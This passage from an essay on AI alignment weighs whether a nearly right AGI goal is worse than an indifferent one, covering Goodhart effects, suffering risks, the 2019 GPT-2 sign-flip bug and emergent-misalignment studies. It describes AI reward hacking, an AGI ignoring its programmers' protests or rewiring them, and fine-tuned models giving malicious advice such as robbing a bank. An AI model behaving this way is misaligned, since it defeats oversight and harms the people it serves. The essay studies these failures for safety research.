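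Loosemore traced these scenarios to an assumption he called the "Doctrine of Logical Infallibility", under which the AI never considers that its reasoning may be wrong once it has reached a conclusion. But a real AI would know that it is fallible. It would know that many of its abstract concepts correspond only loosely to things in the world, that its probabilities contain errors, and that it has to cut its searches short when it runs out of time. The dopamine drip scenario works only if the AI replies "I don't care" when the programmers tell it that the drip is this sort of mistake. Loosemore thought no coherent system could tolerate the contradiction between knowing that it is fallible and acting as if it were not.

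*Is the Doctrine of Logical Infallibility Taken Seriously?*, a LessWrong reply named after one of his headings, says that he misread Yudkowsky. Yudkowsky's AI isn't certain of its conclusions. It listens to the protests, updates its beliefs, and understands that its programmers now regard its goal as a mistake, but it isn't programmed to want what they want.

An example with invented numbers shows why humility doesn't help. Suppose the nanny's utility is the average dopamine level, which is 40 in ordinary life, 100 on a working drip and 0 if the drip fails. At first the nanny is 99 percent sure that the drip will work, so the plan has an expected utility of 99. Doctors then point out problems with the equipment, and the nanny lowers its confidence to 80 percent. The plan's expected utility is now 80, which is still higher than 40. The nanny would drop the plan if the doctors got its confidence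 below 40 percent. But when the programmers say "this isn't what we meant", they change neither the utility of a working drip nor the chance that the drip will work.

The protest matters if the goal refers to what the programmers meant. Suppose the nanny thinks they were equally likely to have wanted high dopamine levels or to have wanted people to live as they choose. The drip scores 100 by the first standard and −1,000 by the second. Even if the equipment is certain to work, the plan is now worth 0.5 × 100 + 0.5 × (−1,000) = −450, and the nanny does much better by asking first.

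Loosemore proposed something similar, "checking code" that compares the AI's plans with what the programmers say they intended. Yudkowsky had called this an extremely good idea, but warned that programmers could get the checking code wrong too. For example, an AI that maximizes its programmers' satisfaction with its code might do best by rewiring their brains. Loosemore found it strange that an AI that is supposed to check before it acts would rewire the programmers before asking them. He has a point, because a rule against doing anything to people without their prior approval would forbid the rewiring. The AI would have a reason to rewire them only if the check were a score to maximize, since rewiring could raise the score. Whether the AI has the rule or the score depends on what people wrote, and they had to write it before the AI was clever enough to help.

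Loosemore ended by arguing that the AI would notice the contradiction in its design and rebuild itself as a "swarm relaxation" system, which balances many weak constraints at once and has no single explicit goal. He noted that about seven billion such systems already work, all of them human, while there are no working examples of an AGI built on pure logic. Such systems are probably less likely to do something as single-minded as putting everyone on a dopamine drip. But the nanny has no reason to rebuild itself this way, since it would expect lower dopamine levels if it did. Such a system also protects people only if their consent is one of its constraints.

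### What models learn from human text

In 2012 both sides were guessing about how an AGI would learn human concepts. Developers now start by training large language models to predict the next word, or piece of a word, in an enormous amount of text, most of it written by people. A model that does well at this stage, called pre-training, has learned a lot about what people want and what they find horrible. Further training then shapes how the model behaves.

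One common way to do this uses a reward model, which is a second network that learns to score answers. People look at pairs of answers and say which they prefer. If r(A) and r(B) are the scores, the reward model predicts that a person will prefer A with probability

P(A over B) = 1 / (1 + e^(−(r(A) − r(B))))

Equal scores give a probability of 50 percent, and a two-point lead gives about 88 percent. Developers adjust the network until its predictions match people's choices. They then train the language model to produce answers that score well, so nobody has to write down what "helpful" means.

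Matthew Barnett argued in *Evaluating the historical value misspecification argument* (2023) that OpenAI's GPT-4, then the leading model, should have made people at MIRI more optimistic. Yudkowsky had written about a genie that is asked to get your mother away from the centre of a burning building and throws her out of it. Soares had shown an audience the scene from *Fantasia* in which Mickey Mouse tells a broom to fill a cauldron and it floods the room, and had called this pretty realistic as depictions of AI go. GPT-4 generally did what people meant, not just what they literally asked, and gave reasonable answers to ethical questions. Barnett thought developers would soon be able to ask such a model whether an outcome was good or bad, and use its answers as a "human value function" about as reliable as an ordinary person's judgement.

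People at MIRI replied that they had never expected a superintelligence to have trouble understanding human values, and that the hard part was getting it to care about them. Barnett agreed that these were separate problems and that GPT-4 didn't solve the second. But he quoted talks and papers in which MIRI had said it was hard both to specify a function that captures human values and to get an AI to maximize it. One of Yudkowsky's colleagues conceded that neither of them had expected AI to handle language so well so early.

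Barnett seems right about this. His evidence counts against Sotala's premises about definitions and mislearning, because a network learned common-sense concepts well enough to apply them in most conversations, even though its architecture is quite unlike a brain's. It doesn't count against the premise that understanding has to guide action.

A function that matches an ordinary person's judgement may also stop matching it when a powerful system searches for high scores. Suppose a reward model gives honest plans at most 10 points, but one plan in a million is worthless and still scores 100. A system that considers ten plans has about a 1 in 100,000 chance of finding such a plan, while a system that considers ten million will almost certainly find one and choose it. Sotala's remark about exploiting differences between concepts is much more convincing in this setting than as a claim about concepts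 in general.

### Whether training makes a model care

Some people expect "alignment by default", meaning that ordinary training on human data will give AIs roughly good values without any special theory. In *My objections to "We're all gonna die with Eliezer Yudkowsky"*, Quintin Pope expects AIs, like humans, to occupy only a small corner of the space of possible minds, partly because AIs learn from human-written text. Goertzel made a similar point about Yudkowsky and Soares's book in *Why "Everyone Dies" Gets AGI All Wrong*, in October 2025. He wrote that real AGIs will be our "mind children" and will come from a very biased distribution of minds that start out with some version of human values and the purpose of serving at least some humans.

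Program lengths make this view more precise. An earlier section supposed that a program specifying human values must be 500 bits longer than one specifying paperclips, unless the programming language has a ready-made command for what humans want. Pre-training may supply something close to that command. If a model's existing concepts cut the difference to 20 bits (another invented figure), the odds in favour of paperclips fall from 2^500 to 1 to about a million to 1. The answers to twenty well-chosen yes-or-no questions can supply 20 bits, and developers collect far more comparisons than that.

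Yudkowsky and Soares agree, in an answer on their book's website, that learning from human data makes an AI more likely to care about human concepts, but they don't think it helps much. Their analogy is monkeys at typewriters, which are astronomically more likely to produce the first act of *Hamlet*, with the spelling corrected, than the complete works of Shakespeare, but will still fail to produce even that act. The analogy is unfair to developers, who can see a model's output and reward it for getting closer to what they want. It would be fair only if that feedback were the same whether the model had the right goal or a wrong one.

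They argue that it often can't. In another answer on the website, they imagine training an AI to paint a barn red. It might end up liking red barns, smooth arm movements, bright colours, or approving looks from its trainer. All of these produce a red barn, so the trainer's approval can't distinguish between them, even after a thousand more barns. The motives lead to different behaviour only when the AI is in a new situation or becomes much more capable.

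Their favourite evidence is human evolution, which "trained" people only to pass on their genes. People know this, yet they don't rush to donate to sperm and egg banks. Yudkowsky and Soares ran an online poll in which a mysterious being offers to put one of your chromosomes into each of a million children for $1. Genetically, this equals about 21,739 children, since a person has 46 chromosomes. Of more than 1,500 respondents, 48.9 percent said no. At a price of $10,000, only 30 percent said yes. They warn readers not to take the poll too seriously, since Yudkowsky's followers aren't a representative sample and some people may have distrusted the being.

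*Selective breeding as an alternate analogy for gradient descent* objects that evolution had no plan, whereas developers choose the text and tasks a model learns from. This makes them more like dog breeders, who also control the surroundings their animals grow up in. Breeding is a better analogy than evolution, and a more hopeful one, because breeders have produced many gentle dogs. But breeders select for behaviour they can see, and they have never had to consider how a dog would behave if it became more intelligent than its owner.

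The disagreement is then about what produces a model's good behaviour. Yudkowsky and Soares compare a language model to an excellent actress who learns to predict what each drunk in a bar will do next. She can imitate any of them, but she doesn't become drunk, and if she did, her predictions would get worse. They conclude that a model that predicts kind people, and that developers then train to speak like one, is giving a performance.

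The persona selection model is a more hopeful account of the same training. As Forethought's *Stickiness in AI Behavioral Design* describes it, developers who train a model to give a certain answer teach it to be the kind of entity in its pre-training data that would give that answer. If this is right, training on a modest number of honest and considerate answers could select an honest and considerate character, who would behave well even in situations the training never covered. But the account also implies that developers who train a new model on an older model's answers teach it to be like the older model, including its faults.

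The actress analogy is weak because she has a life outside the bar and had wants before she studied the drunks. A language model has no such earlier life, so any other motives behind the character must have come from pre-training or later training. Barnett, in *Matthew Barnett's Shortform*, allows that GPT-4 might only be predicting morality without caring about it, but finds it more plausible that its good behaviour carries over to new situations as a person's would. Yudkowsky and Soares could answer that this assumes the model is like a person, which they deny. Under either account we would expect the assistant to be polite in ordinary use, so that politeness can't settle which is right.

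Goertzel goes further than Barnett and claims that language models show that intelligence and values are not orthogonal. He grants that in theory an arbitrarily intelligent mind could have an arbitrarily stupid value system, but says that in practice certain kinds of minds develop certain kinds of values. Mammals, for example, are generally more intelligent than reptiles and also more compassionate. He adds that training can meaningfully influence how language models behave, which suggests that people can teach values to machines. This last point supports his optimism better than his claim about orthogonality, because if training can make a model kinder, it can presumably also make an equally capable model crueller. He also doesn't believe that language models will lead to AGI, so by his own account they are only indirect evidence about the systems that will.

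Joe Carlsmith takes a middle position in *How human-like do safe AI motivations need to be?* He considers the worry that training produces a tangle of strange, inhuman drives that happen to earn high rewards but lead to catastrophe when the AI becomes more powerful or meets unfamiliar situations. He takes this worry seriously, but it troubles him less than it troubles Yudkowsky and Soares, especially for AIs of intermediate ability. He thinks those AIs are the most important to get right because people could use them to help make later AIs safe.

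The claim that an AGI will value people because it knows them and lives among them is therefore more plausible than it was in 2012, though for a reason that Goertzel didn't give. Human concepts are now among the first things a model learns, and developers can refer to them in training without defining them. But a drive can involve people in many ways. A model could learn to want their approval, their company or their obedience, and each of these would score well in training. Yudkowsky and Soares expect that most ways of getting something we care about into an AI's preferences would still end badly for us.

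## Whether a nearly right goal is worse than an indifferent one

An AI that has learned to want people's approval, company or obedience has a goal that involves people but isn't quite what its makers intended. This could be better or worse for us than a goal about paperclips, depending on how the outcome changes as an AGI's goal gets closer to the intended one.

### A slope, a cliff or a valley

Most people in this debate would say that an AGI with a goal unrelated to the intended one, such as making paperclips, would lead to a future about as good as a world with nobody in it, and that an AGI with exactly the intended goal would lead to a very good future. They disagree about the goals in between.

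The value of the future might rise steadily as an AGI's goal gets closer to the intended one, so that a goal that is nine-tenths right produces a future about nine-tenths as good. It might instead stay near zero until the goal is almost exactly right, so that even a goal that is 99 percent right is worth about as much as the goal of making paperclips. Or it might drop below zero once the goal begins to concern people, reach its lowest point somewhere short of the intended goal, and then climb steeply.

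An AGI with a nearly right goal is far better than an indifferent one if outcomes improve steadily as the goal gets closer to right (a slope), about equally bad if outcomes stay bad until the goal is exactly right (a cliff), and worse if outcomes decline before they improve (a valley).

The graph is a simplification, because a goal can be nearly right in many ways, and different mistakes may follow different curves. There is also more than one way to measure closeness. Putting a minus sign in front of a goal changes only a few bits of the computer program, but it reverses the order in which the goal ranks outcomes. The new goal is therefore very close to the original when compared as a program, and as far away as possible when compared by ranking.

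### One missing value

The best-known argument that a nearly right goal could still lead to a future worth almost nothing is Yudkowsky's essay *Value is Fragile* (2009). He imagines three such futures. In the first, a mind has almost every human value except our dislike of boredom, so it finds one excellent experience and replays it until the end of time. In the second, a mind values the feelings people enjoy but not the things the feelings are about, so it feels that it has made a discovery or helped a friend without doing either. In the third, a mind makes real discoveries but gives no value to conscious experience, so there is nobody to enjoy them.

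Suppose we give a future a mark between 0 and 1 for each of ten things we value, and an AGI's goal includes all of them except novelty. The mark for novelty will probably be close to 0, because the AGI gains by moving resources from novelty to the other nine. If those nine marks are close to 1, the future scores about 9 out of 10 when we add the marks, but close to 0 when we multiply them.

Neither rule seems right for everything. Losing consciousness would plausibly reduce the value of everything else to zero, while losing humour would be sad but leave a great deal of value. Yudkowsky himself wrote that only some single losses would destroy all value. People also disagree about which losses those are. Carlsmith has friends who would be happy with a future of endlessly repeated bliss, or with life in a machine that supplies only experiences.

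*When is unlimited optimization catastrophic* notes that all the examples in the essay involve leaving something out. A goal can also be slightly wrong because it includes novelty but gives it slightly too little weight. If the mark for novelty falls to 0.9 and the others stay at 1, the product is still 0.9. Carlsmith quotes a broader claim from Yudkowsky, that if you take an exact 1,000-byte description of worthwhile happiness and start to mutate it, the value of what an AI creates from it falls off rapidly. That claim needs an argument that covers small errors of every kind.

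### What a very high score tells you

The closest Carlsmith has found to such an argument comes from work on Goodhart's law, the observation that a measure tends to stop being a good measure when people aim for it. Suppose you judge schools by their exam results. Ordinary schools with better results probably teach better. Now suppose someone with unlimited power and no scruples wants the highest results possible. They print the answers on the exam papers, and every pupil scores 100 percent. You can no longer infer anything about the teaching from the scores, so your best guess is that these pupils know about as much as any others.

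Carlsmith applies this to goals. A slightly wrong goal and the true one may give fairly similar scores to the limited range of plans people usually consider. An AGI that optimizes extremely hard will search a much larger range, where the scores no longer match. Learning that the future has the highest possible score by the slightly wrong goal then gives us no information about how good it is by the true one. We should expect it to be as good as a possible future picked at random, and Yudkowsky expects a random arrangement of matter and energy to be dull and worthless.

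Carlsmith says this argument isn't airtight and its supporters need to say much more about when and why the agreement breaks down. The mathematics can support either conclusion. If a plan's score is its true worth plus an independent error, and both follow the same bell curve, then on average half of any advantage in the score is real. A plan that scores 10 points above average is on average 5 points better, and one that scores 100 points above average is 50 points better. If the errors are only a third as spread out as the true worth, 90 percent of the advantage is real. In both cases, searching harder keeps helping.

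But if errors are usually small but very occasionally enormous, as with the reward model in the previous section, an extremely high score almost always comes from an enormous error, and the plan's true worth is about average. Then we get Carlsmith's result. We don't know which kind of error an AGI's goal would contain.

Carlsmith also applies the argument to people, since nothing in it is specific to machines. He quotes the writer Scott Alexander, who notes that utilitarians and religious believers both favor giving to charity and oppose stealing from the poor. But pushed to extremes, utilitarianism might fill the universe with rats on heroin, while the religious morality might have us sing praise forever in giant cubes of semiprecious stone. If any difference in values is enough for disaster, most humans are paperclip maximizers from one another's point of view. Carlsmith thinks a great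 many humans would create a much better future than one full of paperclips. If he is right, some differences are survivable, but AIs may well differ from us more than we differ from each other.

*Weak vs Quantitative Extinction-level Goodhart's Law* identifies an ambiguity in claims that optimizing a wrong goal will kill everyone. They could mean that every wrong goal becomes dangerous at some level of optimization, which may differ between goals, or that there is a single level at which all wrong goals are dangerous. If a goal with an error of size e becomes dangerous when an AGI's power exceeds 1/e, then an error of 0.1 is dangerous above a power of 10, and an error of 0.001 above a power of 1,000. The first claim is true in this example and the second is false, because at any given power a small enough error is harmless. A designer who can't eliminate the error can still make the AGI much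 safer by shrinking it.

This matters because developers probably can't achieve an exact match. *Take Goodhart Seriously* (Maier, Maier and David, 2025) argues that training always produces systematic deviations from the intended objective, however well developers specify it. A model may be unable to represent the objective exactly, it learns from limited data, and training doesn't find the best settings. If only an exact match were worth anything, nobody could succeed by training an AGI to pursue the right goal and then letting it run the world.

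Yudkowsky and Soares don't go that far. In *Do you see alignment as all-or-nothing?*, an answer on the website of *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, they say no. They think someone who knew what they were doing could in principle build an AI with some tolerance for error and still get an excellent future. But they expect partial success to be catastrophic too. An AI might act nicely 95 percent of the time for many reasons that would not lead to a happy ending for humanity. In terms of the graph, they seem to expect a small margin for error at the top, followed by a steep drop.

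In *How human-like do safe AI motivations need to be?*, Carlsmith accepts the cliff for AIs that optimize extremely hard for long-term goals for the world. He grants that if those goals aren't exactly right, the result is roughly worthless. But he doesn't think people should build such AIs. He would rather have AIs that follow instructions and refuse opportunities to seize power, and he thinks this approach tolerates much more error. Image classifiers, for example, make some mistakes that no human would make but are still reliable enough to use. All three curves describe an AGI that takes charge and pushes its goal as far as it can, so they don't cover the kind of AI he prefers.

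### Goals that need people alive

If a slightly wrong goal leads to something no better than a random arrangement of matter, the result is also no worse, since a random arrangement almost certainly contains nobody who can suffer. The argument from extreme optimization therefore supports the claim that a small mistake in the goal loses nearly all the value, but if anything it counts against the claim that a nearly right goal is worse than an indifferent one. A nearly right goal could be worse only if the mistake left intact the part of the goal that calls for people.

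Suppose an AGI's makers want people to live long and well, but the goal they give it includes only living long. A paperclip maximizer would kill a patient in constant pain along with everyone else. The AGI with the goal of long lives would keep her alive for a million years and prevent her from killing herself.

A simple formula shows the difference. Let the value of a future be

V = N × q

where N is the number of minds and q is the average quality of their lives, from −1 for misery to 1 for bliss. An indifferent AGI that kills everyone and creates nobody makes N zero, so V is zero. An AGI that gets N right and q wrong multiplies the mistake. Sotala and Gloor (2017), in *Superintelligence as a Cause or Cure for Risks of Astronomical Suffering*, cite an estimate that a single star could support 10^25 minds. If their lives are only slightly worse than nothing, with q at −0.1, then V is −10^24.

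An AGI that cares about people is also open to a kind of blackmail that wouldn't work on a paperclip maximizer, because its enemies can threaten to harm those people. Sotala and Gloor point out that if an AI wants to reduce suffering, a rival AI could create suffering minds to coerce it.

Tomasik's essay on near misses at Reducing Suffering gives a human example, the Buddhist custom of releasing captive animals as an act of mercy. The custom has become a business, and some organizations order birds in bulk from dealers to release. Hunters trap the birds, keep them in appalling conditions, wait for the release and trap them again. If nobody cared about animals, nobody would pay for this. The example shows that concern for animals can add to their suffering, but Tomasik presumes that human concern currently prevents more animal suffering than it causes.

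### SignFlip and MisconfiguredMinds

SignFlip is one of the two main examples of a near miss in Tomasik's essay. In this scenario, an AGI has a utility function V that perfectly represents everything humans value, and its makers tell it to maximize V. A cosmic ray then flips one sign in its memory, so it maximizes −V instead. By definition, it now aims for the worst future it can reach, and it fills the galaxies with suffering.

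If a sign error makes an AGI pursue the opposite of its intended goal, a more accurate description of human values makes the outcome worse. If campaigners have persuaded the makers that insects matter, the AGI would torment insects too. A paperclip maximizer with the same error would merely avoid making paperclips.

Tomasik gives a real example of this from Hillary Clinton's 2016 presidential campaign. Her campaign chairman, John Podesta, received an email that appeared to come from Google, saying that hackers had tried to get into his account. An aide asked the campaign's IT staff whether the email was genuine. Charles Delavan, a staff member, meant to answer that it was "illegitimate" but typed "legitimate", and the hackers got in. Either a correct answer or gibberish would have prevented this.

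In MisconfiguredMinds, people ask an AGI to fill the reachable universe with as many happy creatures as possible. It tries to, but its idea of a happy mind is slightly wrong, so the creatures it makes have slightly abnormal brains and live with severe depression, anxiety or schizophrenia.

Here too, caring about more creatures can make things worse. A cow has about 3 billion neurons and a human about 85 billion, so an AGI could perhaps simulate 28 cows for the price of one human. Suppose you think a cow's suffering matters a tenth as much as a human's. A universe of miserable cows is then 2.8 times as bad as a universe of equally miserable humans. (Tomasik says that the neuron count is only a crude guide to the price.)

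SignFlip is far worse, because the AGI is trying to produce suffering. In MisconfiguredMinds, suffering is a side effect, and Tomasik expects much less of it per unit of space. MisconfiguredMinds is more plausible, though he considers it too simple as well. It requires only that the AGI misunderstand something complicated and be powerful enough for the misunderstanding to matter before anyone corrects it.

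A sign error is also comparatively easy to prevent. Error-correcting memory can fix bits flipped by cosmic rays. Tomasik suggests guarding against human error with sanity checks and several independent teams that each specify the utility function. If each of three teams has a 1 in 1,000 chance of getting the sign wrong, and their mistakes are independent, the chance that all three get it wrong is 1 in a billion. A flipped sign should also be obvious in testing, though one did get into the training of a language model in 2019, as the next section describes.

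Yudkowsky (2017), in *Separation from hyperexistential risk*, gives another reason to think that such disasters are rare. He uses "hyperexistential" for any outcome worse than a quick death for everyone followed by a universe full of paperclips. He thinks the most extreme cases require an AGI that specifically wants or singles out states of the world we would find horrible, which most simple goals don't do. He still wants designers to keep well away from these outcomes, since even a very small chance of one is worth reducing.

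Tomasik thinks that SignFlip and more realistic mistakes like it could be severe enough to make near misses the most dangerous kind of AGI, even if such mistakes are quite unlikely.

One of those more realistic mistakes might be to learn human values too faithfully. Sotala and Gloor describe an AGI that works out what people value from what they have said and done, but gives too much weight to the wrong parts. In Victorian London, some people opposed anaesthetics in childbirth because the drugs might cause improper sexual dreams, which they thought were worse than the pain. Many people have also believed that sinners deserve eternal torture. An AGI that acted on these values could do terrible things even without a flipped sign.

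On the other hand, an AGI that gets most of human morality right may also get the prohibitions right. Tomasik suggests that the AGI in MisconfiguredMinds might know it shouldn't create anyone who is tortured or eaten alive, even though it is wrong about ordinary happiness. Other nearly right AGIs might misunderstand what consciousness is and create very few conscious minds. They would waste the universe but might cause less suffering than an AGI that carried out its makers' wishes exactly, since human wishes aren't always kind.

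The examples in *The AI design space near the FAI [draft]* are milder still. The reader who preferred them to dying added that they might be "significantly better", which seems right for most of them. The virus that makes people blissfully happy until they die still leaves them dead, but they'd presumably prefer it to being taken apart for metal. People whose reward centres an AI stimulates all day are at least alive and enjoying themselves. These futures are horrifying compared with what a Friendly AI could have done, but that doesn't make them worse than extinction. The author needed cases more like SignFlip to show that a near miss is worse than a random AGI.

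One reader thought outcomes worse than extinction were relatively unlikely, but still wanted people to pay more attention to them and complained that discussions of them tended to get shut down.

### Suffering under an indifferent AGI

So far, an indifferent AGI has scored zero because it leaves nobody alive. But it might create new minds for its own purposes, and it would not care if they suffered.

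Sotala and Gloor describe two ways this could happen. The first is what they call suffering subroutines. Pain evolved because it guides behaviour, and it may be the simplest way to do so. An AGI that builds worker robots or software assistants might give them something like pain for the same reason, but might not give them pleasure. According to one theory Sotala and Gloor cite, fear and anger produce specific responses to specific problems, while joy encourages play, through which an animal gradually develops its skills and friendships. An AGI that wants obedient workers, and supplies them with everything they need for their jobs, may have more use for fear than for joy.

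The second is "mind crime", Bostrom's term for the mistreatment of conscious beings inside a computer. To study human psychology, an AGI could simulate people in enough detail that they are conscious, put them in all kinds of situations, and delete them afterwards. To estimate how often intelligent life evolves, it could simulate the history of life on Earth, including all the animals that starved or were eaten.

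How much suffering an indifferent AGI would create depends heavily on what it takes to suffer. If fairly simple algorithms can suffer, the AGI would probably create huge numbers of sufferers. If suffering requires a particular kind of self-awareness, the AGI might create few or none.

An indifferent AGI, such as a paperclip maximizer, has a reason to create few minds that can suffer, since the computers running them use matter that could become paperclips. A near miss like MisconfiguredMinds aims to create minds. Suppose the near miss spends 90 percent of its resources on unhappy minds, while the maximizer spends 1 percent on workers and simulations that can suffer. The maximizer then causes as much total suffering only if its minds suffer 90 times as much per unit of resources spent on them. That is possible, because its goal doesn't rule out agony, while a near miss's goal might.

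Suffering workers aren't unique to indifferent AGIs. An AGI that cares only about humans would be indifferent to everyone else, including its own software. Even an AGI that wants to maximize happiness and minimize suffering might accept suffering workers if they let it settle the galaxies sooner. Sotala and Gloor cite an estimate by Bostrom that each second of delay loses 10^14 potential lives. By that estimate, spending a year designing painless robots would mean a very large loss of potential lives.

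For reasons like these, Tomasik says it's "not obvious" that near misses carry a greater total risk of suffering than paperclip maximizers or successful designs do. He adds that he doesn't know enough about the subject to have a firm opinion.

### How much suffering counts

Even if we knew what each AGI would do, people could still disagree about which was worse. An indifferent AGI might leave an empty world, while a nearly right one might produce a world with both good things and suffering. Which of these is worse depends on how much the suffering counts.

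Suppose a near miss creates 60 happy people for every 40 miserable ones. If a happy life counts as +1, a miserable life as −w, and extinction as 0, the total is 60 − 40w. If suffering and happiness count equally, w is 1 and the total is +20, so the near miss is better than extinction. If a miserable life counts twice as much as a happy one, the total is −20 and extinction is better. The two are equal when w is 1.5.

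If everyone in the near miss is miserable, it is worse than an empty world for any positive w. The good future that the makers hoped for doesn't affect the comparison, because people lose it in both cases. Only the good that a near miss preserves can make up for the suffering it causes.

Sotala and Gloor discuss several moral views that imply different values of w. Classical utilitarians treat happiness and suffering as symmetrical, so they could accept a vast amount of suffering if it were necessary for even more happiness. Prioritarians, who think it matters more to help people the worse off they are, would give the miserable lives extra weight. Some people believe that no amount of happiness can make up for torture, which in effect makes w infinite for the worst lives. Others think we should make existing people happy but have no reason to create happy people. They would count the deaths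 of everyone now alive and the new miserable lives in the near miss as losses, but they wouldn't count the new happy lives as a gain.

It's also hard to tell which lives are worse than no life at all. In a survey of seriously ill hospital patients that Sotala and Gloor cite, a majority thought that being incontinent, depending on a feeding tube or being unable to get out of bed would be worse than death. But these were predictions, and people may adapt better than they expect. Sotala and Gloor also cite a study of people in the slums of Calcutta, who were less satisfied with their lives than richer people but more satisfied than one might guess. Satisfaction isn't the same as freedom from suffering, but someone who is sure that a flawed future would be worse than none might also be underestimating how well people adapt.

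The acceptable risk of a near miss depends on one's moral view. Tomasik supposes, for illustration, that the future will contain about a millionth of the suffering it could. An AGI with the goal of reducing suffering could remove at most that millionth, but if the goal were negated, the AGI would create as much suffering as possible. For someone who cares only about suffering, the goal is therefore too dangerous to give an AGI if the chance of negation is greater than one in a million. Someone who counts happiness equally could gain about as much from success as they would lose from negation, so they might accept any chance below one half. Tomasik calls his calculation simplistic and has no settled view on whether it shows that concern for suffering does harm on balance.

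The safest values for an AGI also depend on which mistake its makers are likely to make. Tomasik points out that a goal that counts only happiness, and not suffering, would be the safest if its sign were flipped, because an AGI that minimizes happiness has no reason to create suffering. But without the flip, the same goal would lead an AGI to fill the universe with minds meant to be happy, and if it was wrong about what makes a mind happy, the result would be MisconfiguredMinds. An AGI whose only goal was to prevent suffering wouldn't create those minds, though with its sign flipped it would be as bad as any AGI could be.

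## How trained AI systems have gone wrong so far

Some of the disagreement about botched and random AGIs can be checked against AI systems whose training has already gone wrong. A failed system might pursue something unrelated to people. It might collect resources or protect itself because this helps with whatever else it is doing. Or its behaviour might be recognizably human but worse, as people who worry about near misses would expect.

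### The reversed sign of 2019

SignFlip has a small real counterpart. In 2019 OpenAI was training GPT-2, a language model, to continue passages from books in a cheerful way. The model had 774 million adjustable settings, according to OpenAI's *Fine-tuning GPT‑2 from human preferences* (2019). *Fine-Tuning Language Models from Human Preferences* (Ziegler et al., 2019) describes the method. Paid workers read a passage with four possible continuations and picked the most "positive and happy" one. A reward model learned to predict their choices, and GPT-2 then learned to write continuations that the reward model scored highly.

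A model that only chases a score may find text that scores well and means nothing. In one test with a different scorer and no safeguard against this, the model continued a passage about a woman's love for a man with strings such as "sound flowed instantly easily easily easily!" The researchers therefore subtracted a penalty for straying from what the original GPT-2 would write:

R = r − βD

Here r is the score, D measures how far the trained model has moved from the original, and β sets the size of the penalty. The best possible model by this formula gives each text a probability proportional to its original probability times e^(r/β). If β is 1, a 10-point advantage in score multiplies one text's probability relative to another's by about 22,000. This greatly increases the chance of an unusual sentence, but gibberish that the original model would have written once in a trillion attempts remains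 very rare.

Then a change to the code introduced a bug that reversed the sign of the reward. Ziegler and colleagues say that this would usually produce incoherent text, which makes sense if the bug negated the whole formula, because −r + βD rewards the model for straying from English. But the same bug also reversed the sign of the penalty, so the penalty's two reversals cancelled out. The resulting formula, −r − βD, trained the model to produce the worst-scoring text that was still good English.

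The workers' instructions told them to rate sexually explicit passages as strongly negative, even cheerful ones. The model quickly learned to write only sexually explicit text, even when the opening was innocent. The researchers were asleep during the training and noticed the problem only after it had finished. They suggested that letting any worker halt the training, as Toyota's workers can stop the assembly line by pulling a cord, would have prevented this.

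Human concerns clearly shaped this failure. The model with the reversed sign wrote what people had most firmly told it to avoid, whereas the model with no penalty wrote nonsense that no one had thought to forbid. This fits Tomasik's claim that a fuller description of human values makes a sign error worse, since the rule against explicit text led the model to write it. But the evidence is a short account of a single training run, with no figures and no comparison run. The model also only minimized a score, and the lowest-scoring text was obscene, which is far from the worst thing that could happen to anyone.

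In a milder case from the same project, a slightly wrong goal led to a slightly wrong result. The researchers wanted good summaries, but the workers preferred ones that copied sentences from the source text, perhaps because copied sentences are easy to check. The resulting models copied whole sentences 71 percent of the time for Reddit posts and 98 percent of the time for news articles. Raters even preferred their output to human-written summaries. The copying did little harm and kept the summaries truthful. The researchers judged 29 out of 30 news summaries accurate, compared with 6 out of 30 from the original model.

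### Bad advice and bad characters

In 2025, Betley and colleagues discovered a much stranger failure, known as emergent misalignment. They fine-tuned OpenAI's GPT-4o, meaning they trained the finished model further on a smaller set of examples. Each of the 6,000 examples paired a request for code with an answer that contained a security flaw. The model then gave malicious answers to questions unrelated to code.

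In *Persona Features Control Emergent Misalignment*, Wang, Dupré la Tour and colleagues (2025) reproduced this result at OpenAI and found that training on bad advice has the same effect. They had GPT-4o write 6,000 questions in each of eight fields, such as health, law and car maintenance, and give each question a correct answer, an obviously wrong one and a subtly wrong one. They then fine-tuned copies of GPT-4o on these sets of answers and asked them 44 questions from the original study. When a user needed money quickly, the copy trained on bad car advice gave suggestions that included robbing a bank and starting a Ponzi scheme.

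The copies trained on correct answers, which were the main control, did not become misaligned. Every set of wrong advice produced misalignment, and subtly wrong advice produced slightly more than obviously wrong advice. When the team mixed good and bad answers, mild misalignment appeared when a quarter of the health answers were wrong, but for code it took three-quarters. The rate of malicious answers varies widely between models. Wang and colleagues cite another team's finding that a model with 14 billion settings could reach 40 percent.

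Fine-tuning on bad answers can cause broad misalignment without wearing away safety training. Wang and colleagues found this with a version of GPT-4o that had never learned to refuse harmful requests. Its misalignment score was 7 percent before fine-tuning, because of a few narrow faults, and it became broadly misaligned afterward. The malice also doesn't have to be copied from subtle traces in the bad answers, which came from a model instructed to be wrong. The team tested this by using reinforcement learning on o3-mini, a model that writes out its reasoning before it answers. It received only a number for each of its own answers, and rewarding wrong answers still made it misaligned.

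Wang and colleagues then examined GPT-4o with a sparse autoencoder, a second network that breaks a model's internal activity into components, many of which correspond to ideas a person can recognize. Of the 2.1 million components, they took the 1,000 whose activity had risen most after fine-tuning and added each to the original model to see whether it caused bad behaviour. The component that controlled misalignment most strongly, which they called the "toxic persona", was normally active on the speech of morally dubious characters and on attempts to get a chatbot to play a character with no rules. Adding it made the original GPT-4o answer like a comically evil character, and subtracting it from misaligned copies suppressed their misalignment.

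One explanation is that a model learns many characters from human text, and training on bad advice strengthens the characters who would give it. Suppose a model initially assigns a probability of 1 in 1,000 to being a malicious adviser and the rest to being a helpful assistant, and that a malicious adviser is 90 times as likely to give a certain kind of bad medical advice. By Bayes' rule, one example of that advice raises the odds in favour of malice from about 0.001 to 0.09, and a second independent example raises them to about 8 to 1. Training isn't literally Bayes' rule, and these numbers are invented, but they show why training on bad medical advice could change what a model says about bank robbery, since a malicious adviser would give bad advice on both.

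In *Data Attribution of Emergent Misalignment with Persona Features*, Vetter, Kaczér and colleagues (2026) looked for the source of these characters. In four open-weight models, which anyone can download, fine-tuning on bad examples strengthened components linked to deception, manipulation, sarcasm and rule-breaking characters, and weakened components linked to the assistant's own identity. Strengthening a single component could produce malicious answers up to 62 percent of the time. The team searched a million web documents for text related to these components and repeatedly found stories about villains and domination.

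This makes it hard to see emergent misalignment as a random draw from possible goals. There is no particular reason for a random goal to include bank robbery, which is the kind of thing a villain in a story would want. Emergent misalignment also fits the earlier point that a goal and its opposite take programs of nearly the same length, since a model that has learned what good advice is has most of what it needs to give bad advice.

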